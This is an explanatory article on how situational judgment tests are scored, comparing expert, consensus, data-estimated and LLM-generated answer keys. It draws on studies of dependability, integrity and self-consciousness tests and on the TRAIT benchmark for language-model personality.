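In *Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality*, Olaru, Burrus and colleagues (2019) compared an expert key and a consensus key on the same answers. Their test measures dependability, a facet of conscientiousness that covers being reliable, responsible and hard-working. They interviewed five working people about times when someone had been dependable or undependable, and turned the stories into 18 workplace scenarios with five responses each.

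In one scenario, a critical report is due by the end of the day, but anyone who follows all the company's procedures will miss the deadline. The responses include working into the night and delivering the report the next morning, telling the supervisor that it will be late, and ignoring the procedures to finish the essential parts on time. Respondents rate how likely they are to do each, from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

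For the expert key, four psychologists rated how dependable each response was, and their ratings had an intraclass correlation of .66. Olaru and colleagues standardised the experts' profile and each respondent's ratings, then scored respondents by their distance from the experts. For the consensus key, they scored each answer by the share of the sample that gave it. If 32% answered "very likely" to a response, everyone who gave that answer got .32.

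The sample was 546 American adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They also filled in a Big Five questionnaire, a questionnaire about their own dependability, and a checklist of things they had done in the past year.

| | Expert key | Consensus key |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | .78 | .78 |
| Fit of a one-factor model (CFI) | .95 | .67 |
| Correlation with self-reported dependability | .46 | .19 |
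| Correlation with the checklist of past behaviour | .29 | .21 |
| Correlation with conscientiousness | .33 | .08 |

The correlation of .08 is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. Consensus scores on a test of dependability were thus almost unrelated to conscientiousness, the broader trait that includes dependability.

The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how well a statistical model reproduces the correlations among the 18 scenarios. In a one-factor model, a single underlying trait influences every scenario, and anything else that affects a scenario affects only that one. Each scenario's correlation with the trait is called its loading, and the model predicts that the correlation between two scenarios is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of .5 and .4 predict a correlation of .20. If the observed correlation is .35, the two scenarios have something besides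 the trait in common.

A statistic called χ² (chi-squared) adds up such mismatches over all pairs. Chance alone produces a χ² about equal to the model's degrees of freedom (df), which is 135 here. The index compares the excess with that of a baseline model in which no two scenarios correlate at all:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (baseline χ² − baseline df)

The excess misfit was 189 − 135 = 54 for the expert scores and 666 − 135 = 531 for the consensus scores. A CFI of .95, which researchers usually regard as good, means that a model with one common trait removes 95% of the baseline's excess misfit. With a CFI of .67, a third of it remains. The consensus scores evidently reflect more than one thing. The equal alphas did not show this, because alpha rises when items correlate for any reason.

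### How a correlation of .80 can hide the gap

People's scores under the two keys correlated about .80, high enough that many researchers would consider the keys nearly interchangeable. The scores probably agree because almost everyone judges certain responses alike. For example, few people say they would ignore the procedures and also take as long as they liked, so a respondent who says so loses points under both keys.

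Even so, the two scores share only 64% of their variation, which leaves room for very different relations to the trait. If the consensus score were related to self-reported dependability only through what it shares with the expert score, the correlation would be .80 × .46 = .37. It was .19. The part of the consensus score that the expert score does not predict must therefore have pulled the correlation down, and its own correlation with self-reported dependability follows from the published figures:

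(.19 − .80 × .46) / √(1 − .80²) = −.30

The same calculation for conscientiousness gives −.31. Among people with equal expert scores, those who answered more like everyone else described themselves as less dependable. One would expect this if very dependable people say they are "very likely" to do the right thing while most respondents choose a milder answer.

Olaru and colleagues give a similar explanation. Because they asked respondents what they would do, the answers reflected how dependable the sample was, and people of middling dependability came closest to the typical answer. They also note that the comparison was flawed because they standardised the ratings for the expert scores but not for the consensus scores, so habits in using the scale could lower only the consensus scores. Some of the gap may come from this difference rather than from the source of the key. To separate the two,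 researchers would have to standardise the ratings and measure their distance from both the sample's mean and the experts' mean.

They tried the consensus key again on a second sample, this time of sales workers, but did not publish the figures. They report that it did about as badly and that its scores did not correlate significantly with any outcome, such as sales or job satisfaction.

The expert key was much better than the other key, but it also had weaknesses. When Olaru and colleagues fitted a model to all three measures of dependability together, the scenarios had an average loading of .21 on what the measures shared and .34 on a factor specific to the SJT. Most of what the expert key captured was therefore not dependability as people report it. The SJT may partly measure people's knowledge of when dependable behaviour is effective.

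### How much the choice of rule matters

De Leng and colleagues scored one test in 28 ways. The test has ten scenarios about integrity at medical school, each with five responses, and 931 applicants in Rotterdam rated how appropriate the responses were on a four-point scale. The scoring methods differed in whether the key came from the applicants or from 16 experts, mostly teachers of professional conduct, and in how they measured agreement and corrected for response habits.

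Alpha ranged from .33 to .73 across the 28 methods. Both extremes came from the key based on distance from the applicants' mean, which gave .73 with raw ratings and .33 with standardised ones. De Leng and colleagues think alpha dropped because standardising reduces the spread of total scores, on which alpha depends. Part of the lost spread probably came from people's habits in using the scale. Someone who favours the ends of the scale does so on every item, which raises alpha without measuring integrity.

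The experts' and applicants' keys did not differ significantly in alpha or in the score gap between applicants of Dutch and non-Western origin. The experts' and applicants' mean ratings correlated .90. Among the 382 applicants who had completed the personality questionnaire, the experts' key had a slight advantage. The four scoring methods that produced a significant correlation with conscientiousness all used the experts' key, but the largest correlation was only .12.

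In *Optimizing the validity of situational judgment tests*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2018) compared how well five consensus rules predicted job performance. At five Chinese companies, 139 managers rated the effectiveness of 157 responses to management problems, knowing the results would count towards promotion. The performance measure combined ratings by the managers themselves, their colleagues and their supervisors.

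| Rule | Correlation with job performance | Correlation with use of the ends of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean, raw ratings | .13 | −.65 |
| Distance from the mean, standardised | .22 | .02 |
| Dichotomised | .15 | −.05 |
| Mode | .26 | .23 |
| Share | .25 | .16 |

The second column shows the clearer result. Under raw distance scoring, about 42% of the variation in scores (.65 squared) was associated with a habit of choosing extreme ratings. The differences in the first column were not statistically significant, and 139 people are too few to establish that .26 is better than .13. Weng and colleagues also tried using the mode rule for options with middling ratings and the share rule for the rest, which raised the best correlation from .263 to .264. The term "consensus key" can refer to very different measurements, since scores under the mode rule correlated only .36 with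 those under raw distance scoring, even though both rules used the same answers and needed no experts.

The share rule did well here and badly in the dependability study. The managers were judging which responses work, which some people can know more about than others, whereas Olaru and colleagues' respondents were describing themselves. The studies also used different outcomes, so the contrast proves little by itself, but it is what one would expect from Legree and colleagues' premises.

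### When two groups agree on a key

The Rotterdam researchers later wrote a longer integrity test, which de Leng, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2018) describe in *Integrity situational judgement test for medical school selection*. It has 57 scenarios with four responses each. The researchers wrote two responses to show honesty or modesty and two to show self-serving excuses for bad behaviour. In one scenario, John learns that Mary has a copy of next week's examination paper and is offering to show it to him. He can look on the grounds that everyone would, look and tell nobody, refuse because he has no right to see it, or refuse and inform the teacher.

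The 367 prospective applicants rated how appropriate each response was from 1 to 6. Their scores depended on the squared distance between their standardised ratings and the average of the other participants. To find out whether more experienced people would have produced a different key, the researchers also had 63 doctors training as general practitioners rate the responses. They then scored the applicants on each response under both keys. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was .93. It fell below .50 for only five of the 228 responses, though the lowest was .11.

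High agreement is unsurprising on such a test, because both groups were asked what is appropriate and had grown up with much the same rules about cheating. The responses were also designed to be far apart, so only groups with very different morals would disagree about which ones were bad. Most participants scored high, so the typical answer was at the honest end. Closeness to the group's typical answer therefore tracked integrity to some extent, and total scores correlated .37 with a questionnaire on honesty and humility.

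The doctors agreed more about the self-serving responses than about the honest ones. Scores on the self-serving responses also correlated more strongly with the honesty questionnaire (.40, compared with .29 for the honest responses). John is clearly right to refuse to look at the paper, but honest people can disagree about whether he should also report Mary.

None of this supports the consensus key for dependability. The doctors and the applicants answered the same question, so their agreement shows that two groups held the same view of what is appropriate. In the dependability study, the experts rated how dependable each response was, while the respondents rated how likely they were to choose it. A second sample of ordinary adults would probably give nearly the same average likelihoods as the first, and the two consensus keys might well correlate above .93, but both would still give the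 most points to people of ordinary dependability.

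## Keys estimated from data

The consensus key for dependability failed because it was based only on how many people gave each answer. An empirical key also uses information about what those people are like. Its weights come from data that link each option either to a criterion or to a latent trait, which a statistical model estimates from the pattern of people's answers.

### Weighting options against a criterion

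To key a test to a criterion, the developer gives the test to a group of people and collects data on the criterion from them. The developer then estimates how strongly each option is associated with the criterion, converts those estimates into points, and checks the scoring on people whose data were not used to set it.

For the presentation item, the criterion can be the self-consciousness questionnaire that our 100 invented respondents filled in. One common measure of an option's relation to it is the point-biserial correlation, which is an ordinary correlation between a yes-or-no fact (whether the person chose the option) and a number:

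r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

Here M₁ is the mean questionnaire score of the people who chose the option, M₀ is the mean of everyone else, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p is the share of people who chose the option. For option A, the formula gives (0.60 + 0.15) / 1 × √(.20 × .80) = .30.

**Invented data: the presentation item keyed to the questionnaire**

| Option | Share | Mean of choosers | Mean of the rest | Correlation | Published points |
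|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Check your clothes | .20 | +0.60 | −0.15 | +.30 | 1 |
| B. Lose your thread | .10 | +0.90 | −0.10 | +.30 | 1 |
| C. Carry on | .45 | −0.50 | +0.41 | −.45 | 0 |
| D. Ask the two colleagues | .25 | +0.06 | −0.02 | +.03 | 0 |

The correlations can serve directly as points. Option D, which the author keyed low, then earns almost no points, but still scores much higher than C. A respondent who questions the colleagues now scores nearly half a point more than one who carries on, and about a quarter of a point less than one who checks their clothes.

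A and B get equal weights, even though people who choose B are more self-conscious, because the correlation also depends on how many people choose each option. A developer can instead weight each option by its choosers' mean criterion score, which gives A 0.60 and B 0.90. The item then correlates .52 with the questionnaire, compared with .50 for the point-biserial weights and .46 for the published key. These gains are small and partly luck, because the weights were estimated and tested on the same 100 people.

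### Overfitting and cross-validation

With 100 respondents, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about .10, so D's true correlation with the questionnaire could easily be −.10 or +.20. An empirical key includes this sampling error in its weights, which is known as overfitting, and each additional option adds another source of error.

The effect can be very large. Suppose a test has k unrelated items with four options each, and nobody's answers have anything to do with the criterion. If the developer weights each option by its choosers' mean criterion score, the resulting scores will still correlate with the criterion in the n people who supplied the data. The correlation will be roughly

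r ≈ √(3k / (n − 1 + 3(k − 1)))

The 3 appears because only three of an item's four means can vary freely once the overall average is fixed. With 22 items, a worthless key would show a correlation of about .64 in a sample of 100 people and about .25 in a sample of 1,000. Its expected correlation in a new sample is zero.

Rarely chosen options cause much of the error in keys estimated from data. If only two people choose an option and both happen to be very self-conscious, with a mean of +1.2, the option gets more points under the mean criterion method than any option in the table. It gets only .17 under the point-biserial method, because so few people chose it. Developers can also merge a rare option with a similar one or leave it unscored until they have more data.

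The main safeguard is cross-validation, in which the developer estimates the weights on one part of the sample and tests them on the rest. To avoid depending on one lucky split, researchers often divide the sample into thirds, build a key on two of them, test it on the third, and repeat until each third has been used for testing. The average of the three results estimates how well a key built this way works in new people. The developer can then build the final key from everyone's data, which makes its weights more stable.

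Findlay (2007), in *The Development of a Hybrid Scoring Key for a Situational Judgment Test*, describes a comparison of six empirical methods by Krokos and colleagues. Much of the apparent accuracy disappeared in a second sample, where only the method based on correlations predicted as well as it had in the first.

Cross-validation checks how well a key works for new people from the same population, tested under the same conditions. Whetzel and McDaniel point out that most studies of situational judgment tests and job performance use current employees, who usually know that the results will not affect their careers. If applicants choose option C because it sounds calm, that choice will no longer distinguish calm people from others, and cross-validation on a random split of the employee sample would not have revealed the problem.

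### Eleven keys for one test

Bergman and colleagues applied their 11 keys for one video-based leadership test to the answers of 181 supervisors in non-academic jobs at a university. Findlay reports that the scores' correlations with measures of leadership ranged from −.03 to .32, and that only the empirical key, the expert key and a hybrid key produced a correlation significantly different from zero. The hybrid added an empirical key to a key derived from a theory of leadership.

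The other eight keys failed, including two more hybrids of the same general type. Someone who tried only one of those eight could have concluded that the test was worthless when the problem was the key.

The sample is too small to rank the keys precisely. With 181 people, a correlation must reach about .15 to be significant, and an observed .32 is compatible with a true correlation from about .18 to .45. A key that just missed significance may be as good as one that just reached it. The difference between −.03 and .32 is harder to explain by chance, although comparing the best and worst of 11 keys makes a large difference more likely.

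A developer can also build a hybrid by giving one key less weight than the other, or by using one key to fill in the other's zeros. If we round D's empirical weight to zero, and the theory-based key scores every low option −1, the second method would give D a score of −1, which restores the author's judgment on the one option where the data didn't support it.

It is unclear whether keys estimated from data generally outperform keys based on judgment. HumRRO states in *Evidence and Experience Based Best Practices Situational Judgment Tests* that the two kinds have similar reliability and validity. Scoring methods that perform similarly on average can still lead to different decisions about individuals. *A Comparison of Scoring Strategies for Operational Situational Judgment Tests* reports that the choice of method can produce "wildly different rank orders" of candidates.

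### Better prediction, less of the trait

Psychologists have also tried empirical keys on ordinary personality questionnaires, where people rate how well a statement describes them. One set of four studies began with 854 US federal law enforcement officers who had answered questions about conscientiousness and emotional stability when applying for their jobs. The researchers later obtained the officers' training grades, results on a written work exercise and supervisors' ratings.

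Under the usual key, which adds up the ratings, the two traits did not predict the outcomes (average correlation −.01). Weighting each response option separately raised the average to .12 in cross-validation, and weighting whole statements raised it to .17. Neither method improved the prediction of supervisors' ratings. Among 783 students, the best empirical key raised the correlation between the conscientiousness questions and first-year grades from .20 to .31. That key also weighted whole statements, so weighting each option separately seems to have added little in that sample.

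Empirical keys also made the questionnaire harder to fake. The researchers asked 81 students to answer honestly and another 81 to answer as if they were applying to a college they really wanted to attend. Under the usual key, the students posing as applicants scored between .5 and .7 standard deviations more favourably on all five broad traits. Under the empirical keys, the gap often shrank to around .2, and in nine of 15 comparisons it was no longer statistically significant. Groups of 81 are too small to show that the faking had disappeared. Conscientiousness also remained easier to fake than the other traits.

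This is probably because applicants cannot guess which statements count. Saying that you leave a mess in your room correlated .03 with grades, while saying that you work hard correlated .25. A student who falsely claims to be tidy therefore gains almost nothing under a key fitted to grades.

This is also a drawback for a trait test, because a key that ignores messy rooms predicts grades better but measures less of orderliness, which is part of conscientiousness. In the key that predicted grades best, some conscientiousness statements even had weights of the opposite sign to the rest. The researchers accept that such keys usually lower internal consistency and weaken the link with the intended trait. That may not matter to an employer who only wants to predict grades or training results, but someone who wants to measure conscientiousness needs a criterion that measures it.

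### The nominal response model

When no such criterion is available, the developer can relate each option to the respondent's other answers on the same test. If the people who lose their thread in a presentation also choose nervous responses at parties and in interviews, the option probably reflects something that runs through all these items. The psychometrician R. D. Bock published a model for this in 1972, called the nominal response model because it does not assume that the options have any order. The probability that a person with trait level θ (theta) chooses option k is

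Pₖ(θ) = exp(aₖθ + cₖ) / Σₕ exp(aₕθ + cₕ)

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The denominator sums over all the item's options, so the probabilities add up to 1. By convention, θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each option has an intercept c, which sets its popularity among people at θ = 0, and a slope a, which determines how its appeal changes as θ rises.

Suppose the slopes on the presentation item are 0.6 for A, 0.9 for B, −1.4 for C and −0.1 for D, and the probabilities at θ = 0 equal the shares in the invented data. To find the probabilities at θ = −1, we multiply each share by exp(−a), where a is the option's slope, and divide by the total. For C, the product is .45 × exp(1.4) = 1.825. The four products add up to 2.252, so the probability of choosing C is 1.825 / 2.252 = .81.

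**Invented parameters: probability of choosing each option**

| Option | Slope | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = +1 | θ = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Check your clothes | 0.6 | .05 | .20 | .38 | .44 |
| B. Lose your thread | 0.9 | .02 | .10 | .26 | .40 |
| C. Carry on | −1.4 | .81 | .45 | .12 | .02 |
| D. Ask the two colleagues | −0.1 | .12 | .25 | .24 | .14 |

The share of people choosing C falls almost to zero as self-consciousness rises. The share choosing D rises at first, peaks a little above the average trait level and then falls, as the most self-conscious people choose A or B instead. A key that scores D as either 0 or 1 cannot represent this rise and fall.

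An option with a slope near zero can still be informative, because only the differences between slopes affect the probabilities. Each one-unit rise in θ multiplies the odds of choosing D over C by exp(1.3), or about 3.7, and roughly halves the odds of choosing D over A. If trait levels in the population follow a normal curve, people who choose D have an average θ of about +0.20, compared with −0.61 for C, +0.63 for A and +0.83 for B. Choosing D is therefore weak evidence of slightly above-average self-consciousness.

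At the start, both the slopes and everyone's trait levels are unknown. The software in effect places people provisionally on a scale according to their answers, estimates how the likelihood of choosing each option changes along that scale, and uses those estimates to place people more accurately. It repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

Nothing in this procedure identifies the trait. If we reverse the sign of every slope and every θ, the probabilities stay exactly the same, so the developer has to decide which end of the scale is the self-conscious one. The scale may also represent something else that the items share, such as a wish to look composed. The model replaces the outside criterion with the assumption that the main thing the items have in common is the intended trait. (Versions with several traits relax this assumption.)

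In *Nominal Response Model Is Useful for Scoring Multiple-Choice Situational Judgment Tests*, Zu and Kyllonen (2020) compared the nominal response model with other scoring methods on two tests. On a test of managing emotions, the model's scores were more reliable than those of seven other methods and correlated more strongly with outside measures. On a test of teamwork, the methods differed only slightly. Zu and Kyllonen suggest that the ambiguity of the items' keys may explain why the results differed between the tests. This makes sense, since a flexible model has little to add when the right order of the options is already clear.

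Rijmen (2011), in *The Latent Class Model as a Measurement Model for Situational Judgment Tests*, proposes a model that sorts respondents into a few classes instead of placing them on a single scale. Each class has its own probabilities of choosing each option. Such a model could separate people who carry on because they are calm from people who carry on because they did not notice the laughter, but only if the two groups also answered other items differently.

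### Using option curves to check an expert key

The same curves can help a developer who wants to keep an expert key. In *Evaluation of Different Scoring Rules for a Noncognitive Test in Development*, Guo, Zu and colleagues (2016) analysed 5,564 students' answers to a test with 36 situations from college life. The students picked the most and least likely response to each situation. Experts had given each choice 1, 0 or −1 points.

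For each option, Guo and colleagues plotted the share of students who chose it against total score. Few students have the same total, so each point on the curve is an average over students with similar totals, weighted towards the closest. On a sound item, the curve for the option that earns credit should rise as total score increases. It did on one item, where 70% of students chose the credited "most likely" response.

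The key for another item had an error. The experts had credited both A and C as "most likely" responses, but 95% of students chose A and only 1% chose C. Those who chose C also had much lower average scores (.19 points per item, compared with .46 for A). 79% of students chose C as the least likely response, and students with higher total scores chose it more often. Evidently C should have earned credit as the "least likely" response, but the key deducted a point for it.

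Guo and colleagues corrected a few items in this way after also considering their content, and Cronbach's alpha rose from .74 to .80. The method is partly circular, because the curves depend on total scores computed with the expert key. One bad item among 36 hardly affects the total, but a mistake that runs through most of the key would distort every curve. The researchers therefore redrew the curves with totals from popularity and consensus keys, and with the nominal response model. These alternatives do not depend on the experts' judgments, but they all use responses from the same students.

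Guo and colleagues also made a simple key from the model by scoring each option by the rank of its slope. On the presentation item, C would score 1, D 2, A 3 and B 4. This key raised alpha from .80 to .85, an increase that would otherwise require about 15 more items by the Spearman-Brown formula. They also cite earlier work on the same data in which the nominal model's scores had the highest correlations with outside variables.

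Guo and colleagues had a large sample, which matters because the model has many parameters. An item with four options has three free slopes and three free intercepts, so a test of 22 such items has 132 parameters to estimate. They warn that the model can overfit small samples, just as a criterion key can.

### A key cannot vouch for its own criterion

Suppose that scores on the self-consciousness questionnaire reflect both the trait and how much people flatter themselves, and that the two are unrelated. The questionnaire correlates .8 with the trait and .6 with self-flattery. An option that has nothing to do with self-consciousness but correlates .5 with self-flattery will correlate .5 × .6 = .30 with the questionnaire, so it will get the same weight as option A.

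Cross-validation will not expose the mistake, because new respondents flatter themselves too. If the developer then reports a high correlation with the questionnaire as convergent validity, the correlation shows only that the scenario test reproduces the questionnaire, including its faults. The same correlation would be stronger evidence for an expert key, because the experts set the points without seeing anyone's questionnaire score.

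An obvious remedy is to fit the key to one measure, such as self-reports, and validate it against another, such as friends' descriptions or records of behaviour. Friends are biased too, but they probably don't share all of the respondent's biases, so a key that mostly reflected self-flattery would predict their descriptions poorly. Combining several criteria before setting the weights also reduces the effect of each one's particular faults. The nominal response model doesn't need the questionnaire to set the weights, so the questionnaire can be used for validation, although people may also flatter themselves when they answer the scenarios.

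Findlay raises a more basic question: why give the scenario test if the criterion is already available? The test is useful in selection because the criterion is available for the people who helped to build the key, but not for later applicants, who have not yet done the job. This reason is weaker when the criterion is a questionnaire that applicants could simply fill in. The developer then has to show that the scenario test offers something extra, such as greater resistance to faking.

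Criteria based on other people's ratings can be poor too. Findlay describes a study by Ostroff, who keyed an SJT to supervisors' ratings of 57 educators on a training course and checked the key on another 51. Scores under the empirical key showed that the two-day course had worked, but scores under the expert key and the supervisors' own ratings did not. The test may have detected an improvement that supervisors missed, or the ratings may have been a bad criterion whose errors the key reproduced. The correlation between the test and the ratings could not show which explanation was right.

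### What would the data be for a language model?

An empirical key for language models requires a criterion and a sample of respondents. A personality questionnaire is the easiest criterion to obtain, because a model can answer one in seconds. But a model that has learned to describe itself as careful may also choose the careful option in every scenario without doing careful work. A better criterion for conscientiousness would be behaviour on real tasks, such as how often a model checks its calculations without a reminder or admits that it skipped a step. That requires many tasks and a definition of which behaviour counts as conscientious, so the key would still depend on some of the judgment it was supposed to replace.

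The sample is a harder problem. If each model counts as one respondent, a correlation across ten models has to exceed .63 to reach significance. Models from one developer may also share training data and methods. If models in the same family answer almost alike, thirty models from six families provide little more information than six respondents. Asking one model the same question a thousand times gives a precise estimate of how often that model chooses each option, but no information about differences between models.

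Researchers can create any number of respondents by prompting one model with personas, which are descriptions of characters for it to play. They might tell it to answer as a very self-conscious person in some runs and as a very calm one in others, and use the assigned trait level as the criterion. The weights would probably look excellent, because the prompt contains the word "self-conscious" and the model can choose the option that sounds self-conscious. The weights would therefore reflect which answers the model associates with the trait's label. Cross-validation on more personas would give similarly good results, because the model would be acting out the same labels.

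Less direct personas would make a fairer test. A researcher could describe a character's job, family and past without naming the trait, though the model might still infer a stereotype from the details. A more informative test would check whether weights estimated from the personas predict how unprompted models behave on tasks, using enough unrelated models to make the comparison reasonably convincing.

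The remaining possibility is to estimate the weights on people, because they are plentiful and differ from one another, and then apply those weights to models. This assumes that an option reflects the same tendency in both. Losing one's train of thought might have a counterpart in a model that goes off topic when a user interrupts it. Looking down to check one's clothes has no counterpart in a model, so a weight of .30 estimated on nervous speakers provides no information about a model that picks that option.

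## Keys assigned by the model that wrote the item

A generator key comes with the item. The developer asks a language model for a situation, two responses typical of people high in the trait and two typical of people low in it. The responses the model supplies as "high" score 1 and the others score 0. This avoids the weeks of work an expert panel takes and the hundreds of respondents an empirical key needs. Li and colleagues estimate that 100 such items cost between 2 cents and a dollar. They cite a 2008 estimate of $60,000 to $120,000 for a conventional written situational judgment test for one job.

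### The label comes before the text

Mussel and colleagues also decided which options would be high before writing them. But a human author who notices that a "low" option sounds nervous can rewrite it or change its points. With a generator key, the points reflect what the prompt asked for, and nobody has to read the finished option and judge it.

Suppose a developer asks a model how a speaker might react to the two laughing colleagues, requesting a response low in self-consciousness 100 times and a response high in it 100 times. The "low" prompt produces option C (carry on) 30 times and option D (ask the colleagues) 6 times. The "high" prompt produces C once and D 4 times. The probability that a response came from the "low" prompt is therefore 30/31, or 97%, for a C but only 6/10 for a D. Both options score 0 if they came from the "low" prompt, and D scores 1 if it came from the "high" prompt.

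The developer could check whether each option's text conveys its label by removing the labels and asking the model to classify the options in a new conversation. If the model often gave an option a different label, the text would be unclear. Recovering every label would show only that the model uses the trait word consistently.

### From 71 statements to 8,000 scenarios

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRAIT, a personality test for language models and the largest test considered here with a key of this kind. It covers the Big Five and the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Lee and colleagues started with 71 statements, such as "I'm outgoing and sociable", from two questionnaires for people, and used GPT-4 to expand them in three steps.

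1. GPT-4 turned the 71 statements into 1,600 more specific descriptions, 200 for each trait. One of them describes a preference for sociable hobbies over quiet, solitary ones.
2. For each description, the researchers drew 20 everyday events at random from ATOMIC10×, a database of 6.45 million pieces of commonsense knowledge. GPT-4 picked the five most relevant events and wrote a situation and a question around each, which gave 8,000 scenarios.
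3. GPT-4 wrote four options for each question. The prompt asked for two that a person high in the trait might plausibly choose and two that a person low in it might choose, all under 15 words.

In the scenario about hobbies, someone takes walks to clear their mind, but inviting friends has made the walks social instead of peaceful. The options are to walk alone, to keep the walks social, to take up a quiet solitary hobby, or to invite a new friend to a mindfulness class. The second and fourth are evidently the extraverted answers.

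Lee and colleagues score a model by comparing the probabilities it gives to the four answer letters, averaged over two orders of the options. The most probable option counts as the model's choice, and the trait score is the percentage of scenarios in which that option is labeled "high". GPT-4 scored 92.6 for conscientiousness and 0.3 for psychopathy, averaged over three wordings of the instructions. All such scores depend on the 32,000 labels that came from the prompts.

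The prompt requires two high and two low options for every scenario, even if the situation doesn't naturally offer them. In one agreeableness scenario, an anxious woman at a support group asks the respondent to hold her hands. The high options are to hold them gently and to hold them with a reassuring smile. One of the low options is to offer to listen and suggest breathing techniques. That is less warm than holding her hands, but few people would call it disagreeable. "Low" means only lower than the other two options, so a model that offers to listen scores 0, the same as one that tells a friend to deal with it.

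### What 97.5% counts

Lee and colleagues had two judges check a sample of 200 items. The judges read an option with its situation and question, and guessed whether it was high or low on the trait. They were right 97.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The main text calls them psychological professionals, while the appendix describes two graduate students with a background in psychology. Neither spoke English as a first language, so they also saw each item in their own language.

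The paper does not state whether the percentage refers to items or options, or how it combines the two judges. If it means 195 correct out of 200, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94% to 99%. Whether it refers to items or options matters more than this interval. If 2.5% of items have a fault, the whole test contains about 200 faulty items. If 2.5% of options have a fault, and the faults are independent, about 90% of items (.975⁴) have four sound options and about 770 items have at least one bad option.

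The judges also had to choose between high and low, with no way to answer "neither" or "I can't tell". A judge who guesses at random on an unclear option will match its label half the time. Accuracy would therefore be 97.5% if 95% of the options were perfectly clear and the judges guessed on the other 5%, which would be 1,600 options in the full test.

Accuracy on individual traits could differ greatly from the single figure for all eight. If the sample were split equally, each trait would have 25 items, and if all five errors fell on one trait, its accuracy would be 80%. That trait is probably not psychopathy. If 2.5% of the psychopathy labels were wrong at random, a model that always avoided psychopathic behaviour would score about 2.5, and GPT-4 scored 0.3. Openness, on which GPT-4 scored 58.4, can't be checked this way because nobody knows what the score should be.

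The judges may also have inferred the label from the tone of an option. Lee and colleagues print five extraversion scenarios that GPT-4 wrote from one description. In four of them, a high option opens with "Definitely", as in "Definitely go and enjoy the show". In all five, a low option opens with "Consider", and no high option does. A reader could guess most of these labels without thinking about what the person does. Researchers could test how much tone contributed by rewriting every option in the same flat style and repeating the audit.

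Finally, the judges presumably knew which trait each item was meant to measure, since "high" and "low" only make sense relative to a trait. They could therefore confirm that an option was keyed in the right direction on that trait, but not that it would make anyone think of the trait unprompted. The audit also provides no evidence about who chooses the option, because no people took the test.

### Seven doctoral students check the points

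Li and colleagues showed seven doctoral students in psychology each item with its points and asked them to count how many of the four options had the right score. This is an easier test for the key than a blind guess, because a judge who sees that an option scores 0 may look for reasons to agree.

The first study used seven self-consciousness items from GPT-4 for each of several conditions. The researchers varied the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. The basic prompt contained little more than instructions and examples. The improved prompts added a definition of the trait, a description of the output and its scoring, and an instruction to reason step by step. For comparison, the students also rated 21 items by Mussel and colleagues, translated from German into Chinese.

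| Items | Options with the right score, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 3.49 |
| GPT-4, first improved prompt, four temperatures | 3.67 to 3.90 |
| GPT-4, second improved prompt | 3.90 |
| Human authors, all 21 translated items | 3.57 |
| Human authors, 10 items after selection | 3.80 |

A rating of 3.90 means that the judges accepted 97.5% of the points on average, which happens to match the figure for TRAIT. They accepted only 87% of the points on items written with the basic prompt. They accepted 89% on the human items, but that comparison is unfair because some of the German situations made little sense in China, where declining to give an impromptu birthday speech can cause more embarrassment than giving one reluctantly. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the model's items with the ten human items that suited Chinese readers best. Those ten scored 3.80, and the difference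 from 3.90 was not statistically significant.

In the second study, the November 2025 version of ChatGPT-5 wrote 200 items on five facets in five rounds. This time the researchers did not tell the judges where the items came from. The average rating for scoring was 3.78, so a typical judge objected to the points on about 44 of the 800 options. The rounds did not differ significantly, which suggests a developer can expect similar quality from one run to the next. Openness to ideas had the highest rating (3.88), and compliance, the tendency to give way in a conflict, had the lowest (3.66).

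These averages are more favorable than the judges' ratings of whole items. For 29.5% of the items, at least two of the seven judges thought the item was unsuitable for measuring the trait. For 25%, fewer than six thought the situation was necessary for showing the trait. Li and colleagues conclude that experts still need to review, revise and select the items.

On the scoring question, the average of all seven judges' ratings had a reliability of .68 in the first study and .64 in the second. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single judge's reliability was only about .23 and .20. This is partly because most items got nearly full marks, which left few real differences for the judges to agree on. Still, a developer who relied on one doctoral student to find the bad items would get a rather arbitrary selection.

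### How people answered

The eight self-consciousness items that Li and colleagues gave to 443 adults came from a set of 40 written by GPT-4, eight for each of five facets. The researchers did not edit or select any items, so the results show how well the generator key works without human editing or selection. The table compares the scores with those from the NEO-PI-R questionnaire. The last column gives the absolute value of the correlation.

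| Facet | Alpha, scenarios | Alpha, questionnaire | Correlation with the same facet | Strongest correlation with another facet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consciousness | .75 | .72 | .68 | .53 |
| Gregariousness | .84 | .88 | .67 | .59 |
| Openness to ideas | .70 | .85 | .48 | .46 |
| Compliance | .57 | .58 | .36 | .39 |
| Self-discipline | .61 | .89 | .44 | .38 |

The correlations with the same facet resemble those that Mussel and colleagues obtained with their own key (.41 to .70), although their test had 22 items per facet. A key that reflected only the wording of a prompt, and not how people behave, could not have produced these correlations. GPT-4 evidently encodes a good deal of information about what self-conscious and gregarious people say they do.

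Compliance is the exception. Its scenario scores correlated slightly more with the questionnaire's scales for gregariousness and openness to ideas (.39 each) than with its scale for compliance (.36). Taken at face value, this means that the items measure something other than compliance. But the questionnaire scale is itself unreliable, and random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. A common correction estimates what the correlation would be without that error:

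corrected r = r / √(alpha of one measure × alpha of the other)

For compliance, this gives .36 / √(.57 × .58) = .63. The corrected correlation is about .62 for openness to ideas and .60 for self-discipline, so compliance no longer stands out. The compliance items' correlations with gregariousness and openness to ideas rise less, to about .55, because those questionnaire scales are more reliable. The items therefore seem to measure compliance, but they barely separate it from a general liking for people and ideas.

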